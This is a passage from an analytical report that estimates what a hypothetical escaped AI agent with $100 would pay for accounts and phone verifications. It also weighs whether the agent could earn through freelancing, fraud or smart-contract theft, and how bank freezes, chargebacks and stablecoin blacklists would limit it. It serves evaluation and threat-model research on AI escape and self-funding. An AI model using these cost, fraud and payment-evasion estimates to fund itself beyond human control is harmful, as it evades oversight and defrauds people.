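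Other purchases have gone much worse. Many websites text a code to each new customer's phone number, and some sellers charge to supply a number and pass on the code. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that when researchers bought this service for US Facebook accounts, it worked 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% of the time with another. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the kind of phone number each supplier uses, so many of the failures may reflect Facebook's defences rather than dishonest sellers, though a buyer who pays and gets nothing loses the same amount either way.

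An evaluator needs a scam rate for the particular item and type of seller, because these results don't support a single rate for the underground market as a whole. The evaluator should also expect a higher rate for a first purchase.

### Turning a listed price into an effective price

Suppose a buyer keeps purchasing until something works. If a share *s* of purchases work, the buyer needs 1/*s* attempts on average, and pays the listed price and the cost of handling each time. That gives the formula:

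effective price = (listed price + handling cost) ÷ share of purchases that work

Handling costs cover finding a seller, paying, testing the goods and arguing about a replacement. For an AI agent, most of this cost is computing time. If an account is listed at 20 dollars, costs 4 dollars to handle and has a 60% chance of working, the effective price of a working account is (20 + 4) ÷ 0.6 = 40 dollars, twice the listed price. If a working account lasts ten days, it costs 4 dollars a day.

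The formula holds only if the buyer gets no refund. With honest escrow, the buyer pays the listed price only when the account works, but still pays the handling cost of every attempt. The effective price in the same example would then be 20 + 4 ÷ 0.6, or about 27 dollars, saving the buyer about 13 dollars per working account, minus any escrow fee.

An account's listed price can be misleading. The median Twitter account in the 2013 study cost 4 cents. If the four unfilled orders had not been refunded and every resold account had been useless, the effective price would have been about 4.4 cents, ignoring handling. Thomas and colleagues then helped Twitter suspend 95% of the accounts these sellers had registered, including unsold stock. They immediately ordered about 14,000 more accounts, 90% of which were already suspended on arrival. Two weeks later, 54% of about 6,900 accounts were suspended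 on arrival.

Advertised prices did not rise appreciably during this time. For accounts listed at 4 cents each, the effective price of a working one rose from about 4 cents to 40 cents, then fell to about 9 cents. Someone who only scraped listings would have missed the tenfold increase.

When an item is very cheap, the cost of handling can matter more than the price. The average price of a US phone verification in the Cambridge data is 26 cents. If an agent spends five minutes on each attempt, on a server that costs two dollars an hour, handling adds about 17 cents per attempt. Each working verification then costs about 48 cents if 90% of attempts succeed and about 2.05 dollars if 21% do. These estimates are rough because they combine an average price across many platforms with success rates for Facebook alone, and they assume that the supplier keeps the fee when a verification fails. It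 still seems safe to say that an agent with 100 dollars could afford a US phone verification.

An average also leaves out the risk of running out of money. At 24 dollars an attempt, the imaginary agent can afford four attempts. If each has an independent 60% chance of working, there is about a 3% chance that all four fail. If 80% of sellers cheat, as in Herley and Florêncio's example, the chance is 41%. Real failures are often not independent, because one dishonest seller can supply a whole batch and one round of suspensions can hit accounts from every seller at once. Splitting a small budget among several sellers would reduce the risk from a dishonest seller but not the risk from mass suspensions.

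### What accounts and verifications cost

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index is the broadest source of current prices. The paper behind it, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers phone verifications for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. According to the index's *Methodology*, a program collects prices and stock levels directly from large suppliers, and the typical verification costs about 50 cents. The averages give more weight to verifications with more stock, regardless of sales. The researchers also suspect some suppliers of reselling other suppliers' stock. These are therefore still advertised prices, though sellers who take automated orders have less reason to list a price they won't accept.

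For older accounts, the two studies by Thomas and colleagues are the most useful because they include test purchases. In the later one, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues tracked 14 sellers and initially bought 2,217 phone-verified Google accounts from seven of them. All of the accounts worked on delivery, but Google had disabled 68% within a month.

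Accounts that come with an audience are at the other end of the price range. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) collected 38,000 listings with a combined asking price of more than $64 million.

| Item | Published price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hotmail or Yahoo email account, 2012–13 | $0.004–0.03 | Adverts that Thomas and colleagues collected |
| Twitter account, 2012–13 | $0.01–0.20 (median $0.04) | Test purchases by Thomas and colleagues |
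| Facebook account without a phone check, 2012–13 | $0.10 | Adverts that Thomas and colleagues collected |
| Facebook account with a phone check, 2012–13 | $0.45–1.50 | Adverts that Thomas and colleagues collected |
| Google account with a phone check, 2014 study | $0.085–0.50 | Test purchases by Thomas and colleagues |
| One phone verification, 2024–25 | $0.08 (Russia) to $4.93 (Japan) | Listed prices from the University of Cambridge |
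| Instagram account, often with followers | $298 (median) | Listings in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* |
| TikTok account, often with followers | $755 (median) | Listings in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* |
| Stolen login for a bank account, 2008 | $10–1,000 | Asking prices that Herley and Florêncio reproduce |
| Bank or exchange account that has passed an identity check | No tested price | Adverts that DomainTools describes |

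Advertised prices for a social media account can range from one cent to hundreds of dollars. Most of the difference comes from the audience attached to the account, which matters to a scammer who needs to look popular. An agent that only needs somewhere to receive messages can buy a cheap account.

#### Why the prices differ

Much of the difference between countries comes from the cost of getting a phone number. A verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 8 cents in Russia. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. They recommend regulating SIM cards to make fake accounts more expensive everywhere.

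A high price in one country does little to stop an agent that can use a number from another. As Jon Roozenbeek, one of the Cambridge researchers, points out, an account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most users noticing. The relevant price is therefore the lowest among the countries a provider accepts. Local prices matter when the provider requires a local number, or when other people can see where the number comes from, as they can on WhatsApp and Telegram. Verifications averaged $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, compared with about $0.10 for X and Instagram. In the month before national elections, prices rose an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, probably because people running influence campaigns needed local numbers.

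Stricter checks also raise the price. In the older studies, Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost 4.7 cents on average, compared with 3 cents for accounts without one. Sellers charged 4.5 to 15 times as much for a Facebook account with a phone check as for one without, but even the most expensive of these accounts cost only $1.50.

Google's experience is the best evidence that account prices depend on the strength of verification checks. The price of verified Google accounts fell by 30–40% as sellers found cheaper sources of phone numbers. Google then restricted the sources that sellers abused most, and prices returned to their earlier level. Thomas and colleagues suggest that companies treat a falling price as an early warning that a defence is failing.

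This signal is harder to interpret in the Cambridge data, because a supplier can use one SIM card to verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. The supplier can recover the cost of the card from the most popular platforms and sell verifications for the rest at almost any price. A low price for verification on an obscure platform may therefore reflect only low demand.

#### Verified bank and exchange accounts

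The index includes online banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and cloud providers, which a replicating agent would want to use. But the listed price covers only the phone check. A working phone number may not make it any easier to open an account at a bank that also asks for a passport and a live photograph of the customer.

DomainTools found shops advertising complete accounts, including cloud accounts and verified accounts with banks and payment companies. These adverts show that sellers expect to find people to supply or defraud. None of the test-purchase studies included a verified bank or exchange account, so they provide neither a reliable price nor a scam rate for these accounts.

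The price of a stolen bank login does not fill this gap, because an agent that wants to receive income needs an account it can keep using. A stolen login gives the buyer access to somebody else's account only until that person or the bank notices.

Forged documents aren't a good substitute either. Van Wegberg and colleagues estimated about 2.9 million dollars in sales for a category that combines fake identity cards, other counterfeit documents and counterfeit money, so there is demand for at least some of these goods. *Analysing the digital transformation of the market for fake documents* reports 62 sellers of digital forgeries among the 2,519 sellers on a market that mostly sold drugs. Neither dataset shows how often a forgery passes an identity check.

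### When buying makes the agent's own skill unnecessary

The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can pass identity checks for financial services. An agent without this skill might be able to buy the same result, so the skill saves at most the effective price. If a working phone verification costs at most about two dollars, an agent that can pass the phone check by itself saves no more than the price of renting a server for an hour.

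To buy accounts or identities, the agent must find a seller, recognise obvious cheats and pay in a form the seller accepts. The Cambridge researchers note that large suppliers of phone verifications often use Russian and Chinese payment systems, which might be awkward for an agent with only a cryptocurrency wallet. Thomas and colleagues paid through PayPal, another online payment company and prepaid cards. An agent with no legal identity may struggle to get some of these, and the payment method it needs to buy its first account may itself require an account.

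For verified bank accounts, an evaluator can at least work out what price would make buying practical. If handling adds 4 dollars to each purchase and a share *s* of purchases work, the effective price stays within the hypothetical agent's 100-dollar budget when the listed price is at most 100*s* − 4 dollars. That limit is 56 dollars if 60% of purchases work and 16 dollars if 20% do. The practical limits are lower, because spending the whole budget on one account would leave nothing for a server. A criminal group with thousands of dollars could afford far more, as could an agent that already had an income. The same skill may therefore matter far more for an agent's first account than for its tenth.

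#### When stricter checks bring the skill back

Raising the price of purchased accounts is one way to make an agent rely on its own skill, but the measured increases have been small compared with even a modest budget. Repeated checks may work better, because someone else passed the original check and the buyer may be unable to pass it again.

The studies by Thomas and colleagues suggest that repeated checks would be a serious problem for people who buy accounts. Only 47% of the Twitter accounts the researchers bought came with the password to the email address that had confirmed them, so a second email check could have locked the researchers out of the rest. Sellers typically had access to the phone numbers behind the Google accounts for less than an hour, compared with about a month for ordinary users. A buyer would be in a similar position if a bank asked for a new photograph before a large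 withdrawal. How long a bought account lasts also depends on how often the provider repeats its checks.

Even then, an agent could pay a person to pass the check for it. Its own ability to pass becomes important when the check is strict, the provider repeats it, and neither a seller nor a hired person can pass it at a price the agent can afford. He and Loh argue that cash-out accounts stay expensive in bulk, which suggests that banks and exchanges come closest to this case.

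If AI models become good at passing identity checks, the people who sell accounts can use those models too. More sellers could then produce verified accounts, and competition would probably lower the price, much as cheaper phone numbers did for Google accounts. Even an agent that could not pass the checks would benefit from the lower price. High scores on a realistic identity task may therefore be an early sign that purchased accounts will become cheaper, which evaluators could check by watching market prices.

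#### A task that includes the market

Testers could give the agent 100 dollars of test money, a mock bank with a realistic identity check, and several mock sellers offering accounts they say have passed it. The agent could choose to take the check, buy an account or try both. This would test judgement as well as technical skill, since the agent has to decide how much to risk on a seller it doesn't know.

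Testers could use the measurements to set some of the conditions, such as including phone verification sellers whose goods work between 21% and 90% of the time. No measured values exist for bank accounts, so testers would have to try a range of prices and scam rates and report how the result changes. Some sellers should offer escrow, and at least one escrow operator should be dishonest. After a simulated week, the bank should repeat its identity check, and the agent should get credit only if it can still use the account.

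## Earning money: legal work, fraud and theft

Accounts and servers would soon use up the imaginary agent's $100, so it needs an income. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give a simple condition for an agent to support itself. Over some period, such as a week, its expected revenue must at least equal its operating costs:

expected revenue ≥ model use + outside tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

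An agent with no legal identity also has to pay to replace any accounts that providers close.

Here, revenue has to mean money the agent can spend, which may be much less than what it takes in. Freelancing sites charge fees, clients demand refunds, banks recall fraudulent transfers and launderers take a cut. Some published earnings figures count money the agent never received, such as the prices of work that nobody bought from it or the value of cryptocurrency it took only in a simulation.

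### Work good enough to sell

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, such as drawing a floor plan, editing audio or animating an advert. Most of the projects came from professionals on Upwork, a large freelancing site, who supplied the client's brief, the files they had worked from and their finished work. The median project cost $200 and took a professional 11.5 hours. Three human judges compared the agent's work with the professional's. The agent passed if most judges thought that its work met the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

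When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. Later results in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* are much higher: 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both companies have released stronger models since, so the best pass rate is probably higher now.

Some of the improvement came from better scaffolding and higher spending limits. The Center added a second agent that criticised the first one's work and sent it back for revision. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, lists a limit of $30 per project for its standard tests, whereas the Center allowed $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5.

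Those budgets matter because an agent has to pay for its failures too. The benchmark's "dollars earned" are the prices professionals had charged for the projects an agent passed. Manus scored $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. It passed about six projects, worth about $287 each on average, which is less than half the average for the whole set ($633). If Fable 5's passes were worth the same, it would earn about $45 per attempt (0.158 × $287) by taking on every project. It would lose money if it spent more than that per attempt on average, and its testers allowed it more than three times as much. An agent could do better by taking only work that suits it. The early successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and web-based charts.

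These tests assume that somebody has already hired the agent. The researchers gave it the brief and the files, and in the later tests also a computer with more than 30 professional programs. They excluded projects that required talking to the client, and no client paid for the agent's work. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that such tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not imply that AI could do a whole job.

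An evaluator who builds a similar task should also use human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its scores matched human scores for older models. The automated judge then gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate from human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it submitted was crude and malformed. A client who saw only the picture might pay, then ask for a refund after opening the model.

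### Finding someone to pay

Recent changes in the freelance market both help and hurt a newcomer. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, a freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired after ChatGPT's release, while the hourly rate became more useful. This would benefit an unknown agent with low prices, although a good record evidently still helps.

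However, the small jobs that newcomers usually start with are getting scarcer. According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelancing sites, the number of entry-level projects on Upwork fell 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. A client who once paid for a short translation or a poster can now get one from a chatbot, so clients often no longer need to hire anyone for the jobs an agent does most reliably.

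In trials with real money, agents have generally done best where people provided the most help, as in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money in the first phase, which Anthropic ran with the evaluation company Andon Labs. The agent ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a drink that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

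In the second phase, the researchers used newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for each item, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But people still provided the premises and fridges, delivered and shelved the stock, and checked every purchase. The customers were mostly Anthropic staff, so the agent never had to find any. One employee also had to stop the agent from agreeing to buy onions in advance at a fixed price, a kind of contract that US law bans.

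An AI-run café that depends on the public has had more trouble making a profit. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the fees for running the model equal or exceed the café's revenue, before counting coffee or rent.

Andon Labs tested the newest models with no human help once they had started. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the results, which the company published on December 5, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses. Each business got $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting and email. All 15 lost money. Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, and made no sales.

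This test is harsh in some ways. Few people could make a new business profitable in 77 hours, and the rules banned unsolicited contact with potential customers. Astra also refused to accept some websites' terms of service, which reflects its willingness rather than its ability. But the agents started with a bank account, card and payment service, which an agent with no legal identity would struggle to get, and they still did not make a profit.

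In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents $600 each and let them run until the money was gone. None earned enough to keep going, so the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day. The first money an agent earned on its own was $5, on day 85, when a stranger bought a book of its essays. Masumori and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to the agents, which were much better at solving a problem set for them than at finding one worth solving, and partly to an internet built for humans. Phone checks and CAPTCHAs stopped the agents from creating accounts, so people had to create them.

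The agent that sold the book published an account of its finances, *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, under the name samiopenlife. The figures are not very reliable, because the spending is 79 days multiplied by a daily budget of $30, and the $50 came from an early contract that the researchers do not count as independent income. The obstacles it lists are more useful. One publishing site banned the agent, another suspended it, and all its bids on a job market for AI agents were rejected.

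The most direct comparison of income and costs comes from a funding request on Manifund, a crowdfunding site. In August 2026, a developer in Poland gave an agent a server and a wallet with $21.50 in USDC, a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar, and told it to pay for itself. After a month it had earned $1.11. The server cost about $10 a day, so those earnings would have paid for less than three hours of server time.

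The agent made 50 submissions for bounties, which are rewards for completing a task, and came first twice, once against 128 people, so it was not obviously bad at the work. But it never sold anything directly. The developer also counted 15,155 services on a network where AI agents can pay one another. The median service took in two cents a month, and a single gift card seller accounted for 68% of the network's sales. The developer wants money to continue the project and warns that one agent run by one person proves little. However, the low sales on the network suggest that the problem is not limited to this one agent.

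At least one agent has reportedly earned much more. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that costs about one dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a week of continuous use. An agent with that income and running cost would just about break even. But it would need a publishing site that kept its account open and paid it, and the OpenLife agent lost two such accounts.

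### What fraud losses reveal about earnings

Fraud seems to offer far more money. SecurityWeek reports that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. The table combines the losses with the complaint counts from IC3 (2026). Business email compromise means posing as a manager or supplier to trick a company into sending a payment.

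| Type of crime, 2025 | Reported losses | Complaints | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | 24,768 | about $121,000 |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | 72,984 | about $118,000 |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2.1 billion | 47,794 | about $44,000 |
| Government impersonation | $797.9 million | 32,424 | about $25,000 |
| Credit card and cheque fraud | $282 million | 18,774 | about $15,000 |
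| Non-payment or non-delivery | $503 million | 56,478 | about $9,000 |
| Extortion | $122 million | 89,129 | about $1,400 |

Phishing and spoofing, the most common complaint, is not in the table because it is not among the ten costliest crimes listed by IC3. Its losses must therefore total less than $282 million, or less than $1,500 for each of its 191,561 complaints. Phishing is usually only a first step, and the large losses come from what the criminal does next. A task in which an agent obtains a password tests that first step but leaves out most of the work of turning the password into money.

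None of these averages shows what a newcomer would earn, because they are calculated per complaint and leave out everyone who ignored the scam. A fraudster who contacts 10,000 people and takes $9,000 from one of them grosses 90 cents per person contacted. The criminal may also keep less than the victim loses, because banks recover some payments and money mules and launderers take a share.

Total losses also don't show how unequally criminals share the money. Suppose 1,000 groups take $10 million between them, an average of $10,000 each. If the top ten groups take 90% of it, the other 990 average about $1,010. If half of those make nothing, the typical newcomer's income is close to zero, despite the $10,000 average. The FBI figures cover victims and losses, not offenders, so we can't tell from them whether the money is split this way or evenly. Herley and Florêncio's argument that valuable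 trade moves into closed groups suggests that an unequal split is more likely, and a newcomer would be outside those groups.

The FBI's first figures for fraud involving AI do not settle the matter either. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, victims filed 22,364 such complaints in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million. That is about $40,000 per complaint, roughly twice the average for all complaints. AI may make fraud more lucrative, or criminals may use it mostly in the kinds of fraud that already cost victims the most. Victims may also fail to notice AI when it works well. In any case, the figures cover people who use AI as a tool, and those people can supply the bank accounts and accomplices.

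#### Persuasion under controlled conditions

Researchers cannot responsibly let anyone lose money in a test, so they can only count how many consenting people click a link or reply to a message. These counts don't measure how much money a fraud would bring in, because a victim may become suspicious when asked for money.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested bargaining with real transactions. Claude agents acting for volunteers made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. In a parallel experiment, Anthropic secretly varied which model represented each person. People with the stronger model got better deals, and people with the weaker one did not notice their disadvantage. However, honest trade among volunteers is very different from persuading a wary stranger to send money.

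Agents are also easy to persuade, which makes them vulnerable when they deal with criminals. Anthropic's staff talked the shopkeeping agent into discounts and free goods. One of the OpenLife agents accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who the sender was. An agent holding a lot of cryptocurrency would be an attractive target, because nobody can reverse a completed payment.

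### Stealing cryptocurrency

An agent that steals cryptocurrency may not need to persuade anybody. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds cryptocurrency and pays it out according to fixed rules, and an attacker may be able to take the money if those rules contain a mistake. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, published tests of AI agents on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agents' attacks all took place in a simulation.

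The most informative results concern contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended, since the models could not have read about those attacks. CyberInsider reports that the models exploited 19 of 34 such contracts and took a simulated $4.6 million, or about $240,000 per successful attack. But the researchers had chosen contracts they knew contained valuable flaws, and a real thief would first have to find such contracts.

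In a second experiment, GPT-5 had to search for flaws itself, and it found two it could exploit among 2,849 recently created contracts with no known flaws. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* gives simulated revenue of $3,694 and a cost of about $3,476 for using the model, which leaves a profit of about $218, or $109 per flaw. Covering the cost of the scan was a notable result, but the margin was only 6%. A real thief would also have to launder the proceeds, and might find that somebody else had emptied the contract first or that the stolen tokens sold for less than their quoted price. Any of these could wipe out the profit.

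The experiment also shows why a thief needs capital. Each contract cost about $1.22 to examine, so the hypothetical agent could check about 82 with its $100. If flaws turned up at the same rate, it would have about a 6% chance of finding one. It would need to spend about $1,200 for a 50% chance and about $5,200 for a 95% chance.

Later models have probably improved these odds. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model outperformed every other model it evaluated on an updated version of the benchmark, and expects the expertise needed to develop such attacks to fall significantly as similar models spread. A model that finds twice as many flaws for the same cost would turn a thin profit margin into a large one. But developers can run the same scan before they release a contract, so the easy flaws may disappear as models improve. To learn whether this route is profitable, evaluators should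 repeat the search on new contracts, because a score on old attacks does not include the cost of searching for flaws.

The largest recent theft worked very differently. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). A November 2026 Futurism report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of the exchange's AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

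The thieves took about 1,400 times the simulated total from the 19 contract attacks. Their haul equals 30% of all the losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2025, which suggests how large a share of the money in cybercrime a single group can take. This theft doesn't show what a newly escaped agent could earn, because a state-backed group can work for months without income, while the hypothetical agent has to pay for its server every few days.

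### The first 1,000 dollars

None of the trials shows an agent making $1,000 after costs without an accomplice. Still, the measurements suggest which routes could produce that much and what each would require.

Freelance work needs the least capital. Five jobs at the median price of $200 would bring in $1,000 before fees. If the agent chose jobs it could complete half the time and spent $10 on each attempt, completing five would cost $100, which is within its budget only if it could delay paying for everything else. Finding five clients would be harder, because they would have to hire a freelancer with no history, and a good reputation is harder to buy than a used account or a borrowed name. The agent would also need a site that lets it keep its account until it gets paid.

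Bounties and contests avoid part of this problem, because the organiser mainly judges the submission and may pay in cryptocurrency. The agent in the Manifund trial earned almost nothing this way, but a single reward for a serious security flaw could exceed $1,000. Bounties and contests are probably the best legal route for an unknown agent whose model is very good at finding flaws. An agent with only average skills would earn little from them, since many other people can enter the same contests with the same models.

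Fraud could be the fastest way to gross $1,000, since one victim often loses more than that. For most kinds of fraud, the agent would need an account that can receive the payment and transfer it out, which usually means an accomplice or a money mule. Cryptocurrency fraud is the most important exception, because a victim can send the payment straight to a wallet that the agent opened by itself. The FBI also found cryptocurrency investment fraud to be the most lucrative type of crime in 2025. It is unknown how often an unaided agent could persuade a victim to pay this way.

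Stealing from smart contracts requires no reputation and, until the thief needs ordinary money, no accomplice. But an agent that made the same profit per attack as GPT-5 did in simulation would need about nine successful attacks to clear $1,000, and would spend about $16,000 on the model in the process. It would not need the whole sum at the start, because it could pay for later searches with earlier takings, but it would need enough to get through a long run of failures, and $100 would be too little.

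Small differences in starting money can change which route is best. An agent with $100 has to find someone who will pay for its work or be deceived by it, while an agent with $5,000 from an accomplice could search contracts for weeks without needing anyone's agreement. An income task should state how much money the agent starts with, deduct the cost of every failed attempt, and count only the money the agent can still spend at the end.

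## Receiving and moving money: payment checks, freezes and fees

An agent that has found a client or a victim still has to receive the money and spend it. Several evaluations test this stage by asking the agent to create a cryptocurrency wallet, which is the easiest part because it costs almost nothing and needs nobody's approval. The task had some value in 2023, when METR's agents failed even this step. But passing it is almost no evidence that anyone will send funds to the wallet, or that a seller who checks identity will accept them.

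Suppose an agent tricks someone into paying it $10,000. How much of that it can spend depends heavily on how the victim pays.

### Bank transfers

A transfer has to go to an account in somebody's name, so the agent needs a bought account or a money mule. The victim's bank may block the payment before it leaves, and the receiving bank may freeze the money when it arrives. If the victim notices quickly enough, the banks may be able to return it.

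In the United States, an FBI team helps fraud victims get payments frozen. The victim asks their own bank to recall the payment and files a complaint. If the case meets certain criteria, the team sends the details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. In 2025, the team handled 3,574 domestic cases with losses of $833 million, of which banks froze $507 million (61%).

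The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) adds 326 international cases, in which banks froze $172 million. Subtracting the domestic losses from the combined total leaves about $331 million at stake in these cases, so banks froze about 52% of the money.

Those rates cover only the cases that the team took up, about four in every thousand complaints. The $679 million frozen in total is 3% of the $20.9 billion that victims reported losing. The 3% understates the risk to a thief, because banks also recall payments without the FBI's help, and much of the $20.9 billion never passed through a bank transfer. The true rate for an ordinary fraudulent transfer probably lies between 3% and 61%.

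The size of the fraud probably matters, since the average case had about $298,000 at stake and the team might never take up a $10,000 fraud. If a thief has already moved the money to a second account, the team can ask for a freeze there too, but each move gives the thief more time. The FBI describes account takeovers with 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts, far more accounts than an agent with $100 could buy.

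An agent that earns its money honestly is less likely to have payments recalled, because a satisfied client has no reason to request a recall. But it needs the same kind of account, and a bank that discovers a false identity can freeze honest earnings too.

### Card payments

To accept card payments, a seller needs a merchant account from a bank or payment company. The buyer's bank approves each payment, the card network passes it on, and the seller's bank pays the seller. Any of the three can refuse. The buyer can also dispute the charge many months later, which reverses the payment (a chargeback). If the seller has disappeared by then, the seller's bank has to cover the cost, so banks are careful about which sellers they accept.

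*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes what this caution costs a risky business. An ordinary shop might pay less than 2% of each sale, while a processor for high-risk sellers might charge 10% or more, plus up to two dollars per transaction. These processors commonly hold back another 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days in case of later disputes.

On $10,000 of sales, a high-risk seller would therefore get about $8,000 fairly soon, ignoring per-transaction charges, and another $1,000 three to six months later if nothing went wrong. An agent that has to pay for its server every few days might not last long enough to collect the $1,000.

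Legitimate providers also monitor accounts after opening them. GoDaddy, which offers payment accounts to small businesses, monitors all of them and may close one for suspicious activity or because several customers dispute charges. It generally refuses companies on the MATCH list, an industry list of merchants that lost earlier accounts, so a seller whose account is closed may have trouble opening another.

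#### What happened when merchant accounts closed

There is good evidence that card payments were once a bottleneck for online crime. McCoy and colleagues recall finding in 2011 that three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in over 95% of the spam emails they studied. A spammer could replace a lost domain name within minutes for a few dollars, but losing a bank could mean forfeiting hundreds of thousands of dollars in withheld revenue and spending weeks finding a replacement.

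The researchers tracked 40 sales programmes, mostly for unlicensed medicines and counterfeit software, over two years to see what happened when sellers lost their banks. They bought goods repeatedly and recorded which bank took each payment. During this time, brand owners began complaining to the card networks about particular merchant accounts, and nearly all of those accounts disappeared within 30 days.

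Forty-eight accounts disappeared after complaints. The researchers' next purchase from the seller went through a different bank in 33 cases and the same bank in five. In the other ten cases (21%), they could not buy from the seller again, but this also happened after 34 of the 185 disappearances (18%) that did not follow a complaint. Complaints were therefore much better at forcing sellers to change banks than at putting them out of business.

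Counterfeit software was different because one manufacturer complained about all the programmes and then about each new account they opened. Card sales collapsed, and some programmes announced that they were closing. McCoy and colleagues believe the complaints worked because they were persistent, since even a bank that specialises in risky customers has little to gain from an account that is sure to bring complaints.

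Sellers also adapted. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes payment processors that try to spot and reject investigators' test purchases while letting real customers through. Recorded Future's *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience* reports that scam shop operators now try to hide the link between their websites and merchant accounts, which suggests that the accounts are hard to replace.

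### What cryptocurrency changed

When a victim pays in cryptocurrency, the agent doesn't need a bank or merchant account, and neither the victim nor a bank can reverse the payment. But a victim who has only ordinary money must first buy cryptocurrency, usually through an exchange, and either their bank or the exchange can refuse the transaction.

To get ordinary money, the agent needs its own exchange account. The exchange may check the agent's identity at sign-up and can later restrict the account's balance if the police ask.

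Many payments use stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and promises to keep at a steady value, usually one dollar. The two main ones are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. The issuer can freeze these tokens wherever they are held. *StableAML* (2026) explains that issuers have special privileges in the token's smart contract that let them stop a particular address from transferring or redeeming its tokens. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) notes that Circle's terms reserve the right to do this.

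According to EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, Tether often freezes addresses at the request of police before formal proceedings begin, and sometimes acts on its own analysis of transactions. A holder's funds can therefore be frozen before they know about any investigation.

Tether put the total it had frozen at more than $4.4 billion in April 2026. By November the total was over $7 billion, according to the Korean news report *AI 쓴 사기 조직, 수익성 4.5배…체이널리시스·트론·테더 DCTF 가동* (채, 2026). These totals don't give a freeze rate, because nobody knows exactly how much criminal money passed through the same tokens undetected.

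Reported freezes suggest that stablecoin issuers concentrate on large sums. Whale Alert's *Tether froze $4.2B in USDT over 3 years* (2026) cites a count by the analysis firm Elliptic of about 5,700 blacklisted wallets holding roughly $2.5 billion, or about $440,000 each. That average is rough, because Elliptic's total is lower than Tether's own and a few very large wallets may account for most of it. Still, an agent with a few thousand dollars would probably face the greatest risk of a freeze if the money came from a theft that somebody was already tracing.

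#### A freeze rate from one enormous theft

Investigators knew how much hackers stole from Binance in October 2026, so the actual share frozen or seized can be calculated. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports Elliptic's estimate of $6.43 billion stolen, of which issuers and others had frozen or seized $2.85 billion (44%) by November 20.

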